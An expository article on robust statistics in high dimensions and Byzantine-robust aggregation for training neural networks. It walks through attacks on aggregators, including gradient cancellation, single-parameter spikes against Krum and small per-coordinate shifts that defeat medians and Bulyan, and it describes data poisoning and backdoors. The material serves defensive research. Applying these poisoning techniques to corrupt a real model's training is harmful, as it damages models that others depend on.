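# Robust statistics in very high dimensions and the training of neural networks

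## Corrupted training data, averages and gradients

Robust statistics studies estimates that stay accurate when some of the data is wrong. The bad data may come from a faulty instrument, a clerical error or a person who wants the estimate to fail. The basic question is when one can still recover the mean if a fraction ε of the samples is corrupt. The University of Washington's *Introduction to robust statistics* (2025) traces this question to work by Peter Huber, John Tukey and others in the 1960s and 1970s.

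That question arises at an unusual scale in neural networks. Training a network means averaging batches of vectors many thousands of times, and each vector has millions or billions of coordinates. Somebody who corrupts a few of the vectors corrupts the average, and perhaps the network with it. An obvious remedy is to replace the ordinary average with a robust one. Whether the guarantees of robust statistics would still hold depends on several claims, some mathematical and some about how networks behave in practice.

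### The mean, the median and the breakdown point

The mean of the measurements 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 is 6, and so is their median, the middle value when they are sorted. If a forger changes the 8 to 1,000, the mean jumps to 204.4 but the median stays at 6. The median is still 6 if the forger also changes the 7 to 1,000. By changing a third measurement, the forger can move the median to 1,000 or any other value.

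The breakdown point puts a number on this. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, defines it as the largest fraction of the data that somebody can replace while the estimate stays within a finite distance of its original value. For the mean it is 0. For the median of n numbers it is (n − 1)/2, rounded down, divided by n. That is 2/5 in the example, and it approaches one half as n grows. (Some authors count differently. *Non-asymptotic analysis and inference for an outlyingness induced winsorized mean* uses a 1983 definition by Donoho and Huber, the smallest fraction that drives the estimate beyond any bound, which gives 1/5 for the mean here and 3/5 for the median. The facts are the same.)

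No method can reliably estimate a mean when an attacker controls half or more of the sample. Bahng and Zhang (2026) explain why in *Robust Statistics*, their notes on an MIT lecture. If two populations have means that lie far apart, an attacker who controls half of the sample can replace half of the draws from either population with draws from the other. The statistician then sees the same even mixture in both cases and cannot tell which population was the real one. Everything that follows therefore assumes that ε, the corrupted fraction of the sample, is below one half, and usually far below.

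Loh points out that the breakdown point is a coarse measure. It shows whether a forger can send the estimate to infinity, but not how far the forger can move it short of that. Suppose the forger replaces the 4 and the 5 with 1,000s. The remaining honest values are 6, 7 and 8, and the median is now 8. The estimate has not broken down, but it is off by a third. For training a network, the useful measure is this finite error, the distance between the computed average and the true mean of the honest vectors. The literature on attacks calls it the bias.

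### Two models of contamination

How large the bias can get depends on what the attacker may touch. Huber proposed the classical model in 1964, as *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) recounts. Each observation comes from a mixture,

P_ε = (1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the honest distribution and Q is any distribution the attacker chooses. The attacker adds bad points, and does so without looking at the good ones.

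Recent theory mostly uses a harsher model called strong contamination. As Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) define it in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, an attacker inspects all n uncorrupted samples, then replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. Bahng and Zhang add that the attacker knows which algorithm the statistician will run and has unlimited computing power.

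Suppose two of the five observations are forgeries of 1,000. Under Huber's model, the other three are a random selection of the honest values, so the median is 6, 7 or 8. Under the strong model, the attacker deletes the 4 and the 5, so the median is always 8. Deleting honest points helps the attacker even without forgeries, because it shifts the centre of the remaining points.

Writers use these names loosely. Bahng and Zhang, for instance, call the strong model "Huber contamination", so a theorem's label is worth checking against its definition. Experiments can also use a weaker attacker than the theorems in the same paper. In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019) proved their results under strong contamination, but in their experiments the attacker only added points.

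A hostile machine in a training run falls between Huber's model and strong contamination. It may see what the honest machines sent and shape its own contribution accordingly, which Huber's model does not allow, but it cannot choose which honest machines drop out, as strong contamination would allow. A guarantee proved under strong contamination more or less covers all of these cases.

### How training averages gradients

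A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss function measures how badly the network does on a given example. The gradient of the loss on that example is a list of numbers giving, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Its dimension, d, is therefore the number of parameters.

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, repeats one short cycle. The trainer draws n examples, computes a gradient for each, averages them, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the average:

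w_new = w_old − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n.

Here w is the vector of parameters, the g's are the gradients, and η is a small step size. The n gradients may come from n examples on one computer or from n machines that each hold some of the data.

Even toy networks have a large d. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, trained a network with two layers of 200 units to recognise handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, so the first layer needs 784 × 200 weights plus 200 offsets, or 157,000 parameters. The second layer needs 40,200 and the ten outputs need 2,010, for a total of 199,210. Their other digit network had 1,663,370 parameters. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, say d is typically more than 2³⁰, about a billion, for modern networks. Lidin, Sarfi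 and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a language model with 72 billion parameters.

A plain mean of such vectors is as fragile as a plain mean of five numbers. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved it in two lines. Let U be any vector at all. If the other n − 1 participants send g₁ to gₙ₋₁, the attacker sends

n·U − (g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁).

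The honest contributions cancel, and the average is exactly the attacker's target, U. Suppose four honest machines send (1, 2), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 1), whose mean is (1, 1). If a fifth machine sends (−9, −9), the average becomes (−1, −1), and the network takes a step that makes it worse. The proof covers any weighted sum with non-zero weights, so weighting some participants more heavily does not help. An attacker who cannot see the honest vectors cannot set the average exactly, but can still send a vector long enough to outweigh them.

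Blanchard and colleagues call such a participant Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a machine that may behave in any way. Their examples include stalled processes and skewed samples of data, so the term does not imply malice. An aggregator is any rule that turns n vectors into one, such as the mean or the coordinate-wise median. A Byzantine-robust aggregator is one whose bias stays bounded whatever the Byzantine participants send.

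### Where the bad vectors come from

In centralised training, one organisation gathers the data and computes every gradient. An outsider can plant examples in the data, which is called data poisoning, but cannot submit a forged gradient. Lee and colleagues cite work that found it fairly practical to poison 1 to 5 percent of the samples. The attacker can influence gradients only through the planted examples, and so has less freedom than someone who writes a gradient directly.

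Federated learning gives some participants that freedom. McMahan and colleagues, at Google, coined the term for training in which the data stays on users' phones. A central server sends the current parameters to a random selection of phones. Each phone computes an update from its own data, in most versions by taking several training steps and sending back the net change. The update still has d coordinates, and the server averages the updates, weighting each by the number of examples used to compute it. Since the server never receives the data, it cannot easily check that an update came from real examples. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, cite production systems at Google, Apple and Meta and report that federated learning has scaled to millions of devices.

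Some recent projects go further and let strangers help train a language model from scratch. *Agora* (2026) describes training an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days with 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards. Lidin and colleagues let anybody with at least eight high-end Nvidia chips join and leave their 72-billion-parameter run at will. Because they did not trust a plain average, they used a validator to score contributions by applying them to the model and measuring the change in loss on a small batch of data, though it could test only some of the participants in each round. The system also scaled each update relative to the median length, so that no single participant could dominate by sending an enormous vector. This scaling defeats the crudest use of Blanchard and colleagues' trick, but it doesn't restrict a vector's direction.

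### What attackers want

An untargeted attack aims to ruin the model's overall accuracy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), calls this an availability attack because it makes the model unusable. A targeted attack causes errors on a small set of chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. A backdoor attack makes the model do what the attacker chose when a trigger appears, and behave normally otherwise. In the first published backdoor attack, from 2017, the researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the network learned to assign any image with the patch to the attacker's class.

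NIST notes that untargeted attacks can usually be detected from ordinary accuracy figures. A backdoored model can still have normal accuracy, so researchers also report an attack success rate, the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model classifies as the attacker intended.

It also matters whether an attack is adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. A defence that stops every older attack may have been tested only against attacks that were not designed to defeat it.

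### The argument for carrying robust statistics over

The goal of training is to reduce the expected loss over all possible examples. The gradient of that loss is the expected value of the gradient on a single example, so it is "simply a multivariate mean vector", as Prasad, Suggala and colleagues put it in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018). Any method that estimates a mean robustly therefore also estimates this gradient robustly, and can be used in gradient descent.

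Prasad and colleagues assume that the expected loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The loss of a neural network is not convex. Diakonikolas and colleagues list neural networks among the models that *Sever* can handle. Their procedure trains a model normally, computes each example's gradient at the final parameters, discards examples whose gradients lie far out along the direction of greatest spread, and trains again. Lee and colleagues replace the ordinary average with a robust one at every training step, and propose this for both centralised and federated training.

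A bound on the bias is appealing because it holds for any vectors the attacker might send, whereas a filter built to catch one kind of backdoor fails against the next kind. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, describe the hope as "a principled limit on the effect of attacks".

The aim is to show that a network trained with a small fraction ε of corrupt vectors is nearly as good as one trained only on honest vectors, however many parameters it has. The argument requires five premises. If any of them fails, the guarantee no longer holds, though the aggregator may still help in practice.

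1. There is an estimator whose bias stays small, relative to the spread of the honest vectors, at any dimension d. A proof that an attacker can force a bias that grows with d against every possible estimator, even when the honest vectors have limited spread in each direction, would refute this.

2. The gradients of honest participants meet the conditions that the estimator's guarantee requires. Measurements on real networks would refute this if they showed honest gradients so widely spread that the permitted bias is larger than the gradient itself.

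3. A trainer can compute the estimate at the size of a real network, at every step. It would be enough to show that any method which keeps the guarantee needs far more time or memory than training itself.

4. A small bias at each step leads to a good final model, because the errors do not build up over thousands of steps. A training run in which the bias stayed within its bound throughout, and which still ended with poor overall accuracy, would be a counterexample.

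5. An attacker has to shift the average in order to do harm. Lee and colleagues allow that this may be false, and a backdoor that works although the average never strays noticeably from the honest mean would show that it is.

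## How far an attacker can move each kind of mean or median

The first premise of the argument is that some estimator has a small bias at any dimension, which is not true of the familiar medians. Most of the arithmetic uses one example, in which the honest vectors have a million coordinates, each drawn independently from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. An attacker adds vectors until they make up 10% of the sample, so ε = 0.1. The familiar medians can then be off by more than 100, while the proven lower bound on any estimator's error is about 0.14.

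### One dimension, and the floor under every method

With a single coordinate, the attacker's best move against the median is to place all the added numbers far to the right. The honest numbers then make up 90% of the sample, and the median is the point x with half of the whole sample below it:

0.9 Φ(x) = 0.5,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below x. The solution is x ≈ 0.14. It makes no difference whether the forgeries lie at 10 or at 10 billion. Under strong contamination the attacker can swap the lowest tenth of the honest numbers for high ones, and gets further: now Φ(x) − 0.1 = 0.5, and x ≈ 0.25.

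No other estimator can guarantee an error below 0.14 against added points. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) gives the proof, which uses two Gaussian populations whose means are 0.28 apart. Their bell curves overlap so much that the attacker can use the added 10% to fill in the places where one curve lies below the other, making the two mixtures identical. An estimator must then give the same answer for both populations, and that answer is at least 0.14 away from one of the two true means.

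This floor is roughly proportional to ε, and more data does not lower it. It applies in any number of dimensions d, since the two means can differ along a single direction, but the proof does not show that it rises with d. In one dimension the median's worst-case error equals the floor exactly, so the natural next step is to take medians of vectors.

### Medians of vectors

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the first coordinates, then of the second coordinates, and so on, and puts the results together as a vector. To attack it, one sends copies of a single vector whose every coordinate is huge. Each coordinate of the result then moves by 0.14. By Pythagoras, d shifts of 0.14 at right angles to each other combine to

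√(d × 0.14²) = 0.14 √d,

which is 140 when d is a million. That is the whole origin of the square root of d: a tolerable error in each coordinate, repeated d times. For 72 billion coordinates the same sum gives about 37,000.

An error of 140 matters even though a typical honest vector lies √d = 1,000 from the true mean. The honest deviations point in different directions, so they cancel when one averages many vectors, while the error of 140 remains however many one collects.

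The trimmed mean also works one coordinate at a time. It discards the f highest and the f lowest values, where f = εn is the number of corrupt vectors, and averages the rest. If the attacker sends huge values, trimming removes all of them, but it also removes the lowest honest values. The remaining values are lopsided and average about 0.21. Over a million coordinates, this moves the trimmed mean a distance of about 210.

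The geometric median treats each vector as a whole. It is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all n vectors. One can picture every vector pulling on the point with a force of the same strength, however far away it is, until the forces balance. Lai and colleagues show what goes wrong in high dimensions. Suppose all the corrupt vectors lie far away in one direction, along which the honest vectors happen not to vary. The corrupt tenth pulls with its full strength in that direction. The honest vectors lie about √d away, almost entirely sideways, so when the point has moved a distance t, each of them pulls it back with only t/√(t² + d) of its strength. The forces balance when

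0.9 t/√(t² + d) = 0.1,

or t ≈ 0.11 √d. For a million coordinates the geometric median is off by about 112.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed for Byzantine participants, returns one of the vectors it receives. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version that returns the vector with the lowest score, where a vector's score is its average squared distance to the n − f vectors nearest to it, counting itself. On the example data, this is a poor estimate of the mean even without an attack, because every honest vector is about 1,000 away from the mean. MultiKrum removes some of that noise by averaging the m vectors with the lowest scores.

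A simpler method is to delete outliers and take the ordinary mean of the rest. Any vector much farther than √d from a rough centre is plainly corrupt. But Diakonikolas and Kane describe an attack that places all the corrupt vectors at distance √d, in the same direction. Their distance doesn't distinguish them from honest vectors, so they aren't deleted, and together they move the mean by ε√d, or 100.

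If the attacker scatters corrupt vectors at distance √d in random directions, a statistician may be unable to tell them from honest ones, and so can't be expected to delete them all. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that leaving them in does no harm, because scattered errors largely cancel. The attacker can move the mean a long way only if many corrupt vectors push it in roughly the same direction, which a statistician can detect.

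### Looking in every direction

The attack on the coordinate-wise median succeeds because that median is computed separately along each of the d coordinate axes, while the shifts add up along a diagonal. The honest vectors still have a standard deviation of 1 along that diagonal, so the estimate is off by 140 standard deviations. An ordinary median of the data projected onto the diagonal would be off by only 0.14.

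The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data that a flat boundary through it can cut off, over all directions of the boundary. The Tukey median is the deepest point. For Gaussian data, its bias is of order ε in every dimension, the same order as the lower bound for any estimator, so the bias need not grow with d.

Computing the Tukey median exactly is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many problems that computer scientists believe have none. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a related method that checks a grid of directions fine enough to stand for all of them. The number of directions grows exponentially with the dimension d, which makes the method infeasible even for d = 200, let alone for the 199,210 parameters of the small digit network. The known shortcuts lose accuracy as d grows, and similar hardness results apply to nearly all the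 classical robust estimators. In 1997 Peter Huber complained that the proposed techniques could not handle even a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) quotes his remark as its challenge.

The way around this is to check the variance in each direction instead of the median. Suppose the corrupt vectors, a fraction ε of the total, move the mean by δ in some direction. Then on average they must lie δ/ε out in that direction. Their contribution to the variance along it is at least

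ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε.

With ε = 0.1, moving the mean by 1 adds about 10 to a variance that should be 1, and moving it by 100 adds about 100,000. Spreading the corrupt vectors out instead of bunching them together adds even more variance.

Variance is much easier to work with computationally than the median here, because standard linear algebra can find the direction of largest variance in polynomial time, without trying directions one by one. That direction is the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which records the variance of each coordinate and how each pair of coordinates varies together.

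### One run of the filter

Filtering turns this into an algorithm. The user supplies ε and an upper bound on the variance of the honest vectors in any direction.

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the vectors that remain.
2. Find the direction of largest variance. If the variance along it is close to the honest limit, return the mean and stop.
3. Otherwise, project every vector onto that direction, remove or down-weight those that lie far out along it, and go back to step 1.

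In one run on a large sample of vectors with 10,000 coordinates, the honest 90% have mean zero and standard deviation 1 in every direction, so each is about 100 from the true mean. The attacker places 6% of the sample at distance 100 in a direction u and the other 4% at distance 50 in a perpendicular direction w. No test based on distance would catch either group, because the first is about as far from the true mean as the honest vectors are and the second is closer.

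Before filtering, the plain mean is off by 6 units along u and 2 along w, an error of 6.3. In the first round, the largest variance is about 565, in a direction within two degrees of u. The honest vectors lie in a narrow band along that direction, and the first corrupt group is about 100 units away, so the filter removes that group. In the second round, the largest variance is about 103, along w, and the filter removes the second group. In the third round, no direction has a variance much above 1, so the filter stops and returns the mean of the honest vectors.

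A cleverer attacker would avoid such obvious clumps. Suppose the filter stops when no variance exceeds 1.23. The attacker can then place all of its vectors, 10% of the total, at a distance of 1.9 in one direction. The total variance in that direction is just under 1.23, so the filter removes none of them and the mean moves by 0.19. In practice the limit is looser. The procedure that Choudhary and colleagues describe stops at roughly 4.5 to 9 times the honest variance. At nine times, the attacker can place its vectors at a distance of about 9.5 and move the mean by 0.95, whether there are 10,000 coordinates or a million.

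Step 3 can remove honest vectors by mistake, because some of them also lie far out. For Gaussian data, the filter can look for a cut-off beyond which there are several times more vectors than a Gaussian would produce, and remove everything past it. When only a limit on the variance is known, there is no such tail to compare with. In that case, Diakonikolas and Kane score the εn vectors that lie farthest out by their squared distance along the direction, and remove each with a probability proportional to its score. The highest-scoring vector is always removed, so the procedure must end.

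### Why the answer lies near the honest mean

The proof rests on one condition on the honest data, called stability. Let S be the honest sample before the attack and μ the true mean, and choose units so that the variance in each direction is 1. Diakonikolas and Kane call S (ε, δ)-stable if two statements hold for every direction v (a vector of length 1) and for every subset S′ that keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of S:

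- the average of v·(x − μ) over S′ is at most δ in absolute value;
- the average of (v·(x − μ))² over S′ is within δ²/ε of 1.

Stability means that if an attacker deletes any fraction ε of the honest vectors, the rest still have nearly the right mean and variance in every direction. The size of δ depends on the tails of the data. Deleting the top fraction ε of a Gaussian moves the mean of the rest by an amount of order ε√log(1/ε). This is the δ for Gaussian data, and for any data with the same variance in every direction and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. At ε = 0.1, the expression is about 0.15, ignoring constant factors, and the actual shift is 0.195 standard deviations. Stability holds only when the sample is large relative to the dimension d.

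Stability leads to a certificate. If the corrupted sample has no variance above 1 + λ in any direction, then its plain mean is within order δ + √(ελ) of the true mean. To see why, split the sample into the surviving honest vectors and the corrupt ones, and let D be the distance between the means of the two groups. Consider the variance along the line that joins those means. It has three parts: the variance inside the honest group, the variance inside the corrupt group, and a part due to the gap, which equals ε(1 − ε)D². The honest part is at least (1 − ε)(1 − δ²/ε) by stability, and the corrupt part cannot be negative. So

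1 + λ ≥ (1 − ε)(1 − δ²/ε) + ε(1 − ε)D².

This limits D to the order of δ/ε + √(λ/ε). The corrupt group has weight ε, so it moves the overall mean by εD, which is at most of order δ + √(ελ). The mean of the honest survivors is within δ of the true mean, again by stability, so the total error is also at most of order δ + √(ελ), with no explicit dependence on the dimension d.

It remains to show that the filter does not remove too many honest vectors. It removes vectors only when the variance along the chosen direction is well above 1. Honest vectors cannot account for the excess, and they contribute little of the variance at the extremes, because by stability deleting any ε fraction of them hardly changes the variance. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the corrupt vectors therefore account for at least half of the total score, so in expectation the filter removes at least as many corrupt vectors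 as honest ones. Since there are only εn corrupt vectors to begin with, with probability at least two thirds the filter never removes more than a small multiple of εn honest vectors, and the certificate still applies to the vectors that remain.

If the honest data were stable, low variance in every direction is enough to ensure that the attacker has not moved the mean far. The user does not need to know which vectors were corrupt or whether any remain.

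### The breakthrough of 2016

Two groups independently found efficient methods in 2016. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gave the first whose error does not depend on the dimension d. Earlier efficient methods could tolerate only a corrupt fraction that shrank as d grew. The paper introduced filtering and a slower method that uses convex programming to weight the vectors so that the weighted sample has no direction of excessive variance. Both reach an error of order ε√log(1/ε) for a Gaussian with known covariance.

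Lai and colleagues took a different approach. An attacker can make the direction of largest variance misleading by putting a few vectors far out on both sides of the mean, which raises the variance there without moving the mean, and then shifting the mean in another direction. But discarding or down-weighting the most distant vectors limits the total variance the attacker can add, so the attacker cannot inflate the variance in most directions at once. Their algorithm therefore splits the space in two. It uses the plain mean in the half of the directions with the least variance and repeats the process in the other half until one dimension is left, where it takes a median. The halving makes the estimate slightly less accurate. For a Gaussian with equal spread in all directions, the error is of order ε√log d, and √log d is about 3.7 for a million dimensions.

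These theorems establish the first premise for stable data, but they left open how well the methods would work in practice. When Diakonikolas and colleagues implemented their filter for the 2017 paper, a naive version failed to remove any outliers in many realistic settings because the thresholds in the proof were too cautious. They tuned the thresholds on data, then compared methods on synthetic samples with up to hundreds of dimensions. The error of every earlier approach grew with the dimension, while they report that the filter's error was almost indistinguishable from the error due to sampling noise alone.

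A small gap remains between ε√log(1/ε) and the floor of order ε. Bahng and Zhang state that an efficient algorithm reaches order ε for Gaussians under strong contamination. Diakonikolas and Kane make a narrower claim. They say that a 2018-era refinement of the filter reaches order ε only when the attacker is limited to adding points. If the attacker can also delete honest points, they cite a proof that no algorithm that uses the data only through estimated averages can improve on ε√log(1/ε) in polynomial time. At ε = 0.1 the logarithmic factor is about 1.5, so the gap matters little in practice.

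### When only the variance is bounded

The results so far rely on the thin tails of the Gaussian. If we know only that the honest data has variance at most σ² in every direction, the floor on the error rises from order ε to order σ√ε. Bahng and Zhang illustrate this with two populations. In one, every value is 0. In the other, a fraction 1 − ε of the values are 0 and the rest are 1/√ε, so the mean is √ε and the variance is just under 1. An attacker who corrupts a fraction ε of the data can make either population look like the other. With ε = 0.1, the rare value is about 3.2 and the two means are 0.32 apart.

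Assumptions of intermediate strength give intermediate values for the unavoidable error. Lai and colleagues show that the error can be of order ε^(3/4) when fourth moments are bounded, and Diakonikolas and Kane give ε^(1 − 1/k) for data with bounded k-th moments. With no assumptions, the unavoidable error has no limit, since the attacker can hide the mean completely.

Filtering also achieves the optimal order here, with a bias of σ√ε. The proof is the one above with δ of order √ε. (There is one technicality. Heavy-tailed honest data can include a few wild values, so *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) requires only that a large part of the honest sample be stable.)

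The trimmed mean, by contrast, can err by √ε in each coordinate and so by σ√(εd) overall. This happens when every coordinate independently follows Bahng and Zhang's second population, because trimming discards the rare large values and returns 0 where the mean is √ε. For ε = 0.1 and a million coordinates, the error is 316, while the bound for filtering is 0.32, ignoring constants.

Another weakness of medians is that the median of skewed data is not its mean. Suppose a coordinate is 0 in 60% of the honest vectors and 1 in the other 40%. The median is 0, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so the median is off by about 0.8 standard deviations even with no attacker. If all d coordinates are independent and distributed this way, the coordinate-wise median is off by 0.4√d, and reducing ε does not help. Choudhary and colleagues list a bias of √(εd) for the coordinate-wise and geometric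 medians and √ε for the Tukey median. Those figures cannot hold for all data of bounded variance, because in one dimension all three are the ordinary median, which is off by 0.4 in this example even when ε is 0.

The median-of-means splits the sample into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the averages. Averaging first reduces the skew that can separate the ordinary median from the mean. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) proves that, for one-dimensional data with finite variance, the estimator's bias is of order √ε, which is optimal. For light-tailed data the bias can be as large as order ε^(2/3), which is larger than the optimal order.

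The table gives the worst-case bias, up to a constant factor, for honest data with a standard deviation of at most 1 in every direction. The Gaussian column assumes a standard deviation of exactly 1. Krum's running time comes from Blanchard and colleagues, the plain mean's from simple arithmetic, and the rest from Choudhary and colleagues. All the running times omit constants, and all but Krum's also omit logarithmic factors.

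| Rule | Bias, Gaussian data | Bias, bounded variance only | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | unlimited | unlimited | nd |
| Coordinate-wise median | ε√d | √d | nd |
| Trimmed mean | ε√(d log(1/ε)) | √(εd) | nd |
| Geometric median | ε√d | between ε√d and √d | nd |
| Krum | √d | √d | n²(d + log n) |
| Tukey median | ε | does not vanish as ε shrinks | exponential in d |
| Filtering | ε√log(1/ε) | √ε | εn·d³ |

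### Two yardsticks for the same bias

Papers on Byzantine training often appear to contradict this table, because they measure bias against a different quantity. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, define a robustness coefficient κ by the requirement that

(bias)² ≤ κ × (total variance of the honest vectors)

for every possible set of vectors. The total variance is the sum of the variances over all the coordinates. In these terms d disappears from the results for every rule. Allouah and colleagues find that κ is of order f/n for the trimmed mean when f is small, and of constant order for the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum. They also propose a repair for the last three: replace each vector with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours before aggregating, which brings κ down to order f/n.

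Bareilles and colleagues have since tightened the bounds on κ for Krum and given the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. With n = 100 participants, of whom f = 10 are Byzantine, their formulas put κ between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum and between 0.5 and 2.6 for MultiKrum when it averages 90 vectors. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.125 in this case.

That last bound also covers filtering, and it is consistent with the table. Its worst case is a set of honest vectors that all lie along one line. The total variance then equals the variance along that line, and under the bound the bias can reach √0.125, or 0.35 standard deviations, close to the √ε = 0.32 in the other literature. On such data a trimmed mean is about as good as a filter, but it can be much worse when the honest vectors spread out in many directions. If they spread equally over a million directions, the total variance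 is a million times the variance in any one direction, and a rule with an optimal κ may still have a bias a thousand times larger than the filter's.

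## Attacks on networks trained with medians and similar rules

The coordinate-wise median's error of 140 came from idealised data. It is a practical problem only if attackers can cause a similar error in a real training run and that error is large compared with the gradient. Experiments published in 2018 and 2019 met both conditions on image classifiers with up to about a million parameters, but the attacker usually controlled between a fifth and a half of the participants. Attacks of this kind do little when the attacker controls 1% or less.

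### The first defences for networks

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum in March 2017. They began with a simpler rule, which returns the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two attackers working together can defeat that rule. One sends a vector so remote that it moves the centre of the whole set away from the honest group. The other sends that centre, which then has the smallest total. Krum counts only the distances to each vector's n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, so it leaves the remote vector out of the sum.

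Their theorem guarantees that Krum's output points, on average, roughly along the true gradient, but only if that gradient is longer than η√d·σ. Here σ is the standard deviation of each coordinate among honest participants, and η depends on how many participants there are and how many are Byzantine. With 25 participants, 5 of them Byzantine, η is about 11. For a million parameters, the gradient must then be longer than 11,000σ, although a typical honest vector is only 1,000σ from the mean. Larger batches help, because averaging b examples divides σ by √b. But if the gradient is 100σ long, the batches must be almost 13,000 times larger to meet the condition.

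Krum also slows training because it uses one gradient at each step and discards the rest, including those from honest participants. With n participants, it can need up to n times as many steps as averaging, according to *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019). A reviewer of the Krum paper's conference version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), also wrote that Krum slowed training, but that it did much better than averaging as the number of Byzantine participants rose.

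In March 2018, Yin, Chen and colleagues analysed the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean as replacements for averaging in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. Their main error rates omit the dimension d, and they acknowledge that the full versions may not depend on d optimally. In an experiment, they split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, among ten machines. One machine relabelled every digit y as 9 − y but otherwise followed the training procedure.

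With no corrupt machine, a convolutional network (the usual design for images) reached an accuracy of 94.3%. With one corrupt machine, it reached 77.3% under plain averaging, 87.4% under the median and 90.7% under the trimmed mean. The median and trimmed mean recovered about 10 and 13 of the 17 points lost under plain averaging, but the relabelling was not designed to defeat either rule.

### A large push to one parameter

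El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault had published an attack on Krum and the geometric median a few weeks earlier, in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018). Both rules judge a vector by its overall distance from the others. In high dimensions honest vectors are very far apart, so an attacker can change a single coordinate by a large amount while keeping the vector's overall distance normal.

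Suppose the vectors have a million coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. Two honest vectors are then typically about 1,414 apart. If the attacker sends the honest mean with one coordinate raised by 900, this vector is only about 1,345 from each honest vector, so its score is better than theirs and Krum returns it. One parameter is then pushed by 900 standard deviations. With only 100 coordinates, the push would have to stay below 10 standard deviations. The largest push the attacker can make this way grows with √d.

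One bad parameter can matter because a network's loss has many local minima, and a large push on that parameter can steer training towards a poor one. Krum's theorem guarantees that training will settle, but the resulting model may be useless. *The Hidden Vulnerability* tested the attack on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks had about 80,000 and one million parameters, and the larger one reached roughly 60% accuracy without an attack. The training curves show how far the attack can hold accuracy down when about half of the participants are corrupt, and when about a quarter are.

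The paper's remedy is a two-stage rule called Bulyan. It first applies Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f vectors. Then, in each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it. The second stage removes a spike in a single coordinate. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 participants, so it can tolerate just under a quarter of them being Byzantine. It can also discard most of the values it receives. With 51 participants and f = 12, it selects 27 vectors and averages only 3 values in each coordinate.

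El-Mhamdi and colleagues argued in 2019 that attacks on Krum could also require too much computation to carry out, because an attacker would have to search for the most harmful vector that Krum still accepts. For 100 participants and a billion parameters, they estimated that this would take about 10²⁰ operations per training step. But an attack that needed much less computation had appeared in February of that year, and it worked against Bulyan as well.

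### A small shift in every parameter

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that sends the honest mean plus a modest number of standard deviations in every coordinate. Some honest values lie farther out than the forged ones, so a rule that discards extremes won't necessarily discard the forgeries first. If the attacker controls 24 of 50 participants, it needs only two honest values farther out than its own to control the median. With normally distributed data, that allows a shift of about 1.75 standard deviations.

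The attacker does not need to see what honest participants send. If all the machines draw their data from the same source, the attacker can estimate the mean and spread of the honest vectors from the machines it controls. This takes about as much computation as averaging the vectors from those machines.

Such a shift can outweigh the gradient even though it looks harmless in each coordinate. Suppose that a network has a million parameters, and that the honest gradients have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.1 in each coordinate. The mean gradient then has length

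0.1 × √1,000,000 = 100.

The attacker subtracts 0.5 from the mean in every coordinate. In any one coordinate this is unremarkable, since 62% of honest values lie farther than that from the mean. But the whole shift has length

0.5 × √1,000,000 = 500,

five times the length of the mean gradient. The forged vector is −0.4 in every coordinate, so a step based on it goes in exactly the wrong direction. Krum prefers it to any honest vector, because it lies 500 from the honest mean and they lie about 1,000 away. The coordinate-wise median does better but still fails. If 10% of the vectors are forgeries like this one, the median moves by the usual 0.14 in each coordinate, from 0.1 to −0.04, and the step again goes the wrong way.

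In a network with 100 parameters, the shift would also be five times as long as the gradient, because in this example both grow with √d. But the error becomes easier to avoid as d grows. Measured along the shift, the forgeries lie 5 honest standard deviations from the mean in the small network and 500 in the large one, where a filter with enough vectors would easily find them.

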